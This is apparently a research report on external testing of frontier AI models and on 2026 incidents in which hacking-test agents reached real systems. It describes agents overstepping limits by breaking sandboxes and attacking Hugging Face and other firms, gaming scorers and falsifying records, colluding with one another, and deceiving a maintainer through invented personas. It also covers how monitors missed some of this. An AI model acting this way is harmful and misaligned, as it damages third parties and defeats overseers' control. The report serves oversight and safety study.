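Under the European code, evaluators should get at least 20 business days for most tests. AISI and the safety organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run the tests they already have, but can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Extra information about the model also helps little if evaluators don't have time to read it.

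Developers have release dates to meet, but testing can start well before them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. An outside evaluator who started when the staff did could have had the full 20 days without causing a delay. But the model may change in the meantime, so somebody also has to check the final version. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final configuration. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's own statement that the problem was fixed.

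A lack of computing power can limit evaluators just as much. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free credits to investigate the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. AISI reported that a long run on a practice network with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85, so $400,000 would cover about 4,700 such runs. OpenAI also let METR send requests unusually fast. Without that, the credits would have been of little use in a few days. Free credits make large tests affordable, but evaluators who rely on them depend on the developer to keep supplying them.

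Other people can use an outside evaluator's findings only if the evaluator is free to publish them. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post about the evaluation. Both sides understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR says its conclusions did not change as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". This warning seems right, and it applies to any evaluation on similar terms.

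### What can an evaluator do in 30 days?

The American executive order provides for reviews of up to 30 days, or about 21 working days. That is about the minimum that the European code considers appropriate for most tests.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers 16 February to 16 March and assesses whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored such models. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it.

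METR reached a useful answer about four companies by combining four weeks of work with earlier tests of public models and a separate exercise in which one of its staff attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring. Before it could publish, METR also had to write a private report for each company and get approval for every non-public fact. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise that ran from August to October.

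The terms of publication were better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol, because no company had the right to approve the public report. However, any company could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. Companies could also remove information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions.

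Outside evaluators can run a test and still not get a usable number. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard software. For example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed an expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR left those attempts out, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust, so it relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on test scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models. That was a sensible fallback, but it made the outside evaluation depend on the developer's own evidence.

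Thirty days therefore looks long enough for a prepared team to run existing hacking tests with and without safeguards, read the transcripts and repeat suspicious results. It is too short to build a new practice network and find its faults, or to run a laboratory trial with beginners, and probably too short for a first attempt at examining a closed model's internal activity. Since the order covers only hacking, its limit is workable if the agencies have their tests ready and the developer provides a nearly final version of the model on the first day.

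### Which kind of evaluator?

| Evaluator | Expertise | Independence | Security clearance | Ability to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Knows the model and its training best | Works for the company that wants to release the model | Needs government approval to see classified material | The company decides |
| Paid contractor | Specialist skills and ready-made tests | Needs developers as customers | Needs government approval | Depends on the contract |
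| Independent non-profit, such as METR | Strong in chosen areas; can compare companies | Takes no fees but needs access and goodwill | Needs government approval | Often subject to a check for secrets |
| Government institute, such as AISI or its American counterpart | Experience with many developers' models; can draw on intelligence | No product to sell, but exposed to political pressure | Best placed to obtain it | The government decides |

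Internal teams are essential because only they can watch a model for months. Most of what METR learned about GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour inside OpenAI came from the company's own monitoring. The weakness of internal testing is that the company doing it profits from the release.

Contractors can offer skills that a developer lacks, but their work still needs checking. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes, for example, that Irregular was the contractor in the misunderstanding that left Anthropic's test machines online.

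Non-profit evaluators avoid direct payment from developers. METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need developers' money, but it does need access to their models. METR says that wanting to keep good relations with developers influenced how it designed the Frontier Risk Report and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. METR deserves credit for saying this openly. More donations won't solve the problem, but a legal right of access would. Among the bodies discussed so far, only the European Commission has one.

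Government institutes are the natural choice for tests that involve classified attack methods, but they have the least control over whether their results become public, as the reported pause in CAISI's publications suggests. For the most dangerous models, it makes sense to also use a non-profit that examines the company's internal controls and can publish its findings.

### Deep access without handing over the model

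Evaluators can do almost all of their work without having a copy of the model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator sends analysis programs to the developer's servers and gets the results back. In their comparison, this allows every technique that full white-box access does, except copying the model. The developer has to build and maintain the connection, and the evaluator has to trust that the servers are running the right model.

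Evaluators with remote access must also guard secrets. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff refer to each unreleased model by a codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the people testing a model can see what it writes. METR also checks the backgrounds of new staff and has its security tested at least once a year. A small university group might struggle to afford these measures.

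Working on the developer's premises keeps sensitive material inside the company and lets evaluators ask questions as they arise. To investigate the July incident, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They returned once to clarify how OpenAI had put together the data, and again because their second report had pointed out that the data was incomplete. The extra visits gave them a broader set of transcripts, but there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". OpenAI also defined the period under investigation and limited the public report to 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version.

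Evaluators who stay longer can test a company's defences as well as read its records. In exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, outside researchers spent three weeks trying to get past the systems that monitor each company's internal AI agents. Both times, they found new weaknesses that no test through a public interface could have revealed. But this work takes up the time of the company's security staff, and few outsiders are both skilled and trusted enough to do it.

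In a secure government facility, evaluators can use classified attack methods and targets without showing them to the developer. CAISI can already test models in such settings, and the Microsoft framework that Smith presented in December includes a call for governments to invest in secure infrastructure. These facilities need cleared staff and, if the model runs on site, a lot of computing hardware. The developer also has to trust the government with the model, its most valuable asset, and the public may never learn the results.

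Protected hardware could reduce how much developers and evaluators need to trust each other. A secure enclave is an area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into. The developer loads the encrypted model, and the evaluator loads the encrypted test. The hardware decrypts them only inside the enclave, runs a program both sides have approved and releases only the result they agreed on. It can also issue a signed record of which program ran. An intelligence agency could then test a model without revealing its questions or receiving the weights. A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a developer prove mathematically that a certain model produced a certain score without revealing the model.

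Neither method is ready for routine use on frontier models. Charnock and colleagues say both need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate, and an enclave requires all parties to be online at the same time. In hacking tests, a score alone can also mislead. METR could detect GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating only by examining what the model had done. Evaluators would therefore need the enclave to release transcripts as well as scores, and transcripts can contain some of the secrets the hardware is meant to protect.

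## What happened when test models reached real systems?

Three testing failures became public in the summer of 2026. In each, models that were supposed to attack practice systems acted against real organisations or people. In the first, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, the models broke through their isolation. This was the most serious failure, and METR's six days at OpenAI followed it. In the second, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, the models used an internet connection that nobody knew was open. In the third, which Britain's AISI disclosed on 4 August, they used a connection that the testers had opened on purpose.

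### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran the ExploitGym hacking test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that only a few of its staff used and it never intended to release. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which are separate running copies of a model that can use tools. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents without its usual filters against hacking, and each was meant to work alone on one task. They had no direct internet access, but they got out through unknown flaws in the service that supplied their software packages.

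Much of the trouble started with unsolvable tasks. In its technical report, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in the package service, and began leaving messages there.

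According to METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of Sol. The agents divided up the work, with one handing out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others risked failing their own task to collect information for the group.

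OpenAI (2026) first explained the break-in as an attempt to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could make it accept a false success. Many of the agents were already confident that their task had no real solution.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts at four other services and took over a customer's program on the cloud platform Modal. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios that the platform itself was not compromised. By 19 July the agents also had administrator control over part of OpenAI's research systems and had read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

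OpenAI had several warnings before then:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs left each other messages, and by 26 May some had reached the internet | An internal team noticed both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
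| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made the package service crash, and investigators found that agents had administrator access to it | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents got online again and set up a new way of exchanging messages | The next alert came 11 days later |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken in | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
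| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident |

The clearest missed chance came in early July, when responders knew that models under test had seized control of an internal service, yet the tests were running again two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that agents meant to be isolated were working together. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signs could have triggered an earlier response. Hugging Face, which did not know a test was under way, detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it.

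### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July and by the next day had found six runs, out of 141,006, in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. All six took place in the test environment built by the contractor Irregular, which had stayed online by mistake.

Four of the runs hit the same company, whose web address matched the name of a made-up target. In those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic considered this the most serious damage. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the sixth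 run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it stopped. All the methods were basic, such as exploiting weak passwords and exposed pages.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target. This brought the total to seven runs in four incidents, and meant that the first incident happened about three months earlier than Anthropic had thought. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a much wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity.

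Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Someone watching live would have had plenty of time to step in, but Anthropic mostly reviewed samples of transcripts afterwards. It informed Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July.

### AISI's open internet

To compare a new practice network with an older one, AISI ran an exercise 122 times with seven models, all with open internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions that the exercise did not call for against real people and organisations. No agent attacked AISI's own systems.

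Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. In most of the actions, one agent was trying to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left accounts and messages online that agents in later runs found and used.

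The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, though some actions had limited effects outside the test. It acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the activity had gone on for three days by then. AISI notified the code-hosting site GitHub before publishing its account and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind.

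### Why can't the rates be compared?

Anthropic's original figures work out to one run in about 23,500, and AISI's to one in about 12. These rates do not show that AISI's tests were 2,000 times as dangerous.

Anthropic's total covers every hacking run in which it thought a model could have got online, across many exercises, while AISI's covers the runs of a single exercise, all with open internet access. A model that solves its task on a practice machine has little reason to try other systems, so including many easy or well-built tasks will lower the rate.

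The two organisations also counted different events. Anthropic looked for successful break-ins at real organisations, while AISI included failed attempts, such as messages that the recipients ignored. AISI's rate would be much lower by Anthropic's standard, and Anthropic's would probably be higher if it included failed attempts.

The runs were also not independent of each other. Four of Anthropic's six involved the same company and the same unlucky choice of name. Counting incidents instead of runs gives a rate of one in 47,000. At AISI, later agents picked up what an earlier one had left online. At OpenAI, 533 agents were active on the message board at the height of the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI started, but that share is weak evidence of what one agent would have done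 alone.

The search can also miss cases, as Anthropic's January incident showed. The updated total of seven runs can't replace six in the calculation, because Anthropic hasn't said how many runs the overlooked set contained. The rates are useful for finding which set-ups cause trouble, but not for estimating how often a model will attack a third party.

### Faulty tests or misaligned models?

In July, Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on the set-up, calling them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). The prompts had stated that there was no internet access, so the models could reasonably assume that the companies they found were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew this interpretation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

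To test those beliefs, Anthropic restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger signs of a real network made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that believing everything was simulated was not its only reason for attacking. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw single results from the run, without the earlier history, were also much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Anthropic describes the problem as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, combined with recklessness about harm.

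The reruns also weakened a July finding that Anthropic had presented as hopeful. The internal research model had stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but in most of the reruns it kept attacking, so the original outcome may have been luck. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In the reruns, it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clearer prompt might have prevented the incident with the most serious damage.

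The attack by OpenAI's agents was harder to excuse, because their instructions allowed only one particular flaw as a way in. METR and Redwood found that the agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected the group's research into cheating to be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. All the examples the reviewers found were small experiments, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

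OpenAI traces this behaviour partly to training. Some training tasks were broken or could be cheated, and training rewarded agents that got round the rules. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed systems outside the task more often over time, and serious cases of agents sharing information without permission also became more common. Longer runs and harder tasks then gave agents more opportunity to use what they had learned.

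Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that supports this explanation. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that models could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. But the explanation doesn't fit every case equally well. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and biased reasoning did not become more common during the training runs Anthropic examined.

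Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of models going rogue hides the human decisions behind the incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI's account partly supports her view. According to Out-Law, the possible causes AISI listed included the faulty prompt that made the task look unsolvable in some runs and the lack of explicit rules for using the internet.

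The set-up can't be the whole explanation, because models behaved differently in similar conditions. In some of AISI's runs, agents broke the rules even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. When Anthropic recreated a faulty exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The five models that caused no trouble at AISI are weaker evidence, since some may have lacked the skill. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that similar behaviour at several developers suggests the problem is hard to fix. He said the developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to get rid of it and haven't managed to.

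Out-Law also says some commentators suspect the incidents were a stunt to advertise powerful models. But Hugging Face reported an intrusion by an unknown attacker five days before OpenAI came forward, which is hard to reconcile with a stunt, and AISI has no model to sell.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the incidents had something else in common: "they weren't being monitored." This describes Anthropic and AISI well but is only partly right about OpenAI, whose tools raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI's failure was that the people who responded either let the tests continue or soon restarted them.

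Both explanations are needed. Sealing the network is the quickest fix and would have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and AISI. But a sealed network is only as secure as the software around it, and at OpenAI the models attacked that software, so their behaviour was one of the causes of the containment failure. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also expected that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

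### What did outside reviewers examine?

METR and Redwood had good evidence about what OpenAI's agents did. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. From a random sample of messages, they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. They had much less evidence about why the agents behaved that way. Their agreement with OpenAI was limited to seven questions. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how OpenAI handled the warnings.

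The reviewers also could not run the research model, and OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from the reviewers' public report. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyze the transcripts. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out, and they worried that it described the agents too charitably. OpenAI's account of how training contributed to the agents' behavior therefore rests mostly on its own research.

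METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with the investigators. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers had received the same kind of access to internal systems as employees. Preparing for the review had already led Anthropic to find the January incident. AISI also planned a review by METR, but in August the two were still working out what it would cover.

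On 31 August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own agent tests had found no evidence of agents hacking anyone outside. METR has also collected 44 earlier cases of agents escaping from tests, fabricating results or doing things their users had not wanted, according to The Decoder. The summer's incidents were unusual mainly because of their scale and because they affected third parties.

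### How have testers changed their practice?

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model and others in its family, and OpenAI had locked down the models' weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. On 28 July the company said that no model planned for release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. In a later report, it added that a different internal model had been involved in the 19 July break-in at OpenAI itself. That model was from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had gone through different final training.

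OpenAI now requires high-risk tests to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, with no access to the internet, either directly or through another service. This environment no longer includes the package service that the agents had exploited. OpenAI's automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions used to focus on internal coding work, and the company is now extending it to training and testing. The system is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

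Under this rule, staff need a reason to let a test continue, whereas the default that failed on 27 June required a reason to stop one. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The estimate is plausible but probably optimistic, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside groups, briefly paused its own, and suspended riskier training environments for several weeks. A live monitor now blocks escape attempts before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic checked its recent internal tests and found that models had exploited several faulty sandboxes, though none of these cases had led to a break-in elsewhere.

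Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to a set of practices:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each one. Exceptions need an arrangement with Anthropic for detecting and stopping runs that leave their scope.
- Before the test, the model itself tries to break out of the sandbox under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
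- The tester confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt states which targets, actions and networks are allowed.
- A monitor that knows these limits watches the run and ends it if the model crosses them.

Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second sentence turns out to be false, as it did in Anthropic's tests, the model has no instruction to stay off the internet.

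Anthropic replayed its incidents to several new monitors, and the live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that review a model's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. A monitor therefore also needs evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as a record of the outside addresses it contacted.

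AISI is introducing finer controls on what its practice networks can reach. All its other tests already had these controls. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI is also adding live monitoring and searching its past tests for similar behaviour. It acknowledged that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that decision quickly enough as models improved.

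## How well do controlled tests predict behaviour in production?

Anthropic audits every model before release, but its audits did not reveal that Mythos 5 would attack real systems for hours. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and contained mixed evidence about whether it was real. Anthropic has since added such exercises, but still considers it an open research problem to build tests that show how a model will typically behave in use.

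Tests understate a model's risk if later users get better performance from it than the evaluator did, and overstate the risk if the model faces obstacles in production that the test lacked. Both errors can affect the same score, so adding a safety margin doesn't reliably correct it.

### Scores that are too low and scores that are too high

A better harness can raise a score without any change to the model. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes results from ARC Prize's test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 63%, but 99% with a new adapter connecting it to the test. Attackers can improve their hacking tools in the same way, and they have months to do so after the evaluation ends. They may also use more tokens than the evaluator did, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached AISI's token limit.

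ExploitGym's scores are too low in one respect because many of its tasks are impossible. Mythos Preview succeeded on 17% of all tasks, but on about 27% of the roughly 584 that Epoch AI treats as solvable. The scores are also too high in another respect, because the default version of the test switches off standard protections that an attacker would normally face.

The public version of a model can also perform worse than the model itself. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Fable 5's filters interfered with ordinary benchmarks. When a filter flagged a task in Anthropic's coding tool, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Flagged tasks sent through the programming interface got a refusal. Evaluators had to choose between a "pure" score for Fable 5 and a "practical" one that included refusals and substitute answers. The practical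 score is more useful to a company deciding whether to buy the product, but the pure score better indicates what someone could do with a stolen copy.

### What do ten failures show?

Suppose a model attacks the same practice network ten times and never succeeds. The usual one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is then about 26%. If the model's chance of success in each run is p, its chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true rate were higher, n straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

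The costs below assume $85 a run, AISI's figure for a long practice-network run with Claude Opus 4.6.

| Runs without a success | Upper bound on the success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $850 |
| 30 | 9.5% | $2,550 |
| 100 | 3% | $8,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $85,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $255,000 |

Even a low upper bound on an attack's success rate is not very reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 3% per attempt, an attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. Some developers now publish cumulative figures for this reason. For Astra's system card, the security company Gray Swan tried to hijack the model with malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all attempts were independent and equally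 hard, 8.5% would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt, a figure that would make the model seem much safer.

The bound assumes that the chance of success is the same in every run, that no run affects another, and that the scorer detects every success. These assumptions are easy to violate. At AISI, agents found accounts that earlier agents had left online, so their runs were not independent. A confusing prompt can also make a model fail a hundred times for the same reason, and the calculation would count those failures as a hundred separate pieces of evidence that the model lacks the skill.

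Even if the assumptions hold, the bound applies only to the set-up tested. AISI tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. An evaluator who had run only the second version would have calculated an upper bound of about 1.3%. More runs of that version would have narrowed the estimate, but would not have shown that the rate was thirty times higher with a vaguer prompt.

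### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran without the instructions and safeguards that OpenAI gives its public models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the test settings as "not reflective of" the company's production environments. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation).

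This is good evidence that a rate measured on a stripped-down version poorly predicts what ChatGPT users will see. But the comparison comes from another controlled test, not from live use, and OpenAI designed it after learning what had gone wrong. It is also unclear from "can drop" how often the reduction is that large. In its announcement, OpenAI gave neither the two rates nor the number of runs, and it combined the effects of the harness and the prompt, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

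If the starting rate is high, even a small fraction of it may be too much. In a similar test, OpenAI placed a second flag in an off-limits service next to some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Sol, running without production safeguards and at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on such services in 55.4% of runs. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about one attack in 180 runs. Astra made no such attacks, though OpenAI warns that this doesn't show it would respect every boundary in real settings.

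The hundredfold figure concerns a model that oversteps without being asked to. It doesn't show how well production settings stop a user who wants to attack someone, and it doesn't apply to a stolen copy or to a customer who runs the model with different software and instructions.

Other safeguards have had much smaller effects. OpenAI measured how often models in simulated workplaces caused harm such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks. Adding the default rules on when to ask users for confirmation reduced Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Anthropic checked whether its coding tool's automatic blocking would have stopped the models in its own incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that run looked unusually like a normal exercise. Developers should therefore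 test the stripped-down and public versions on the same tasks and publish both rates.

### How often do models recognise a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it assumes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use when asked which kind they were looking at. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. This score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Among the closed models, the newest from each developer did best.

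These figures measure what models can recognise when asked, which is probably more than they notice unprompted. Apollo Research examined Astra's written reasoning during tests of deception and sabotage. At the second-highest reasoning setting Apollo used, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

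A model's written reasoning also doesn't always show when it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Of individual turns, 6.5% showed internal signs that the model did not mention, only 1.1% contained a stated suspicion, and another 9.4% were unclear.

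Establishing how far recognition changes results is much harder. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises mixed findings. Hua and colleagues deliberately trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during tests as it did with real users. But in experiments by Knecht and colleagues, reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of recognition in Claude Opus 4.7, deception increased by what the company called a modest amount. A recognition rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half the results are wrong, and nobody can use it to calculate a corrected score.

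Some evaluators have set aside results they don't trust. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because the model often recognised them as tests. One outside evaluator has since declined to issue an alignment assessment for the same reason. Withholding such results is better than publishing a reassuring number, but it doesn't show how well the tests predict behaviour in production.

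### Replaying real work

Evaluators can make tests more realistic by starting from real tasks. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use of its models, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had the models Astra and Sol each write a new ending. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so the new actions had no effect on real systems. A monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off monitoring. It flagged 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's.

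To check how realistic the replays were, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of original and replayed endings and asked which was real. Sol picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of replays, far less than in Apollo's scenarios but more than the 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI compared only the tasks on which neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% reduction overall, so the models' stated suspicions of a test probably don't explain the difference between them.

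The number of tasks also mattered. Astra's rate of serious flags was 0.063%, so a test of 500 such tasks would have had a 73% chance of producing no serious flags. An evaluator would need about 4,800 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Replays are only an approximation. OpenAI's engineers don't use the model as its customers do, and a single new turn can't show what happens over several days of work. The earlier part of the conversation also keeps the style of the model that wrote it. Li and colleagues replaced the last nine messages and found that traces of the earlier model still affected judgments about whether a conversation was real. OpenAI therefore treats the results mainly as evidence about internal use.

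### When a model takes real systems for a simulation

Models also misclassify real use as testing. Li and colleagues asked six models about real coding sessions. On average, the models called 41% of the sessions tests when Claude had done the coding, 53% when GPT had and 60% when Gemini had. The questions themselves may have raised these rates, but models that are good at ranking conversations by realism can evidently still mistake many real ones for tests.

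During its incident in the summer of 2026, Mythos 5 concluded, without being asked, that someone had staged its environment. Anthropic reports that the model took the computers' 2026 date as proof. Anthropic suspects that training contributes to this error, because many training tasks take place in simulations and a model that is unsure may assume it is in another one.

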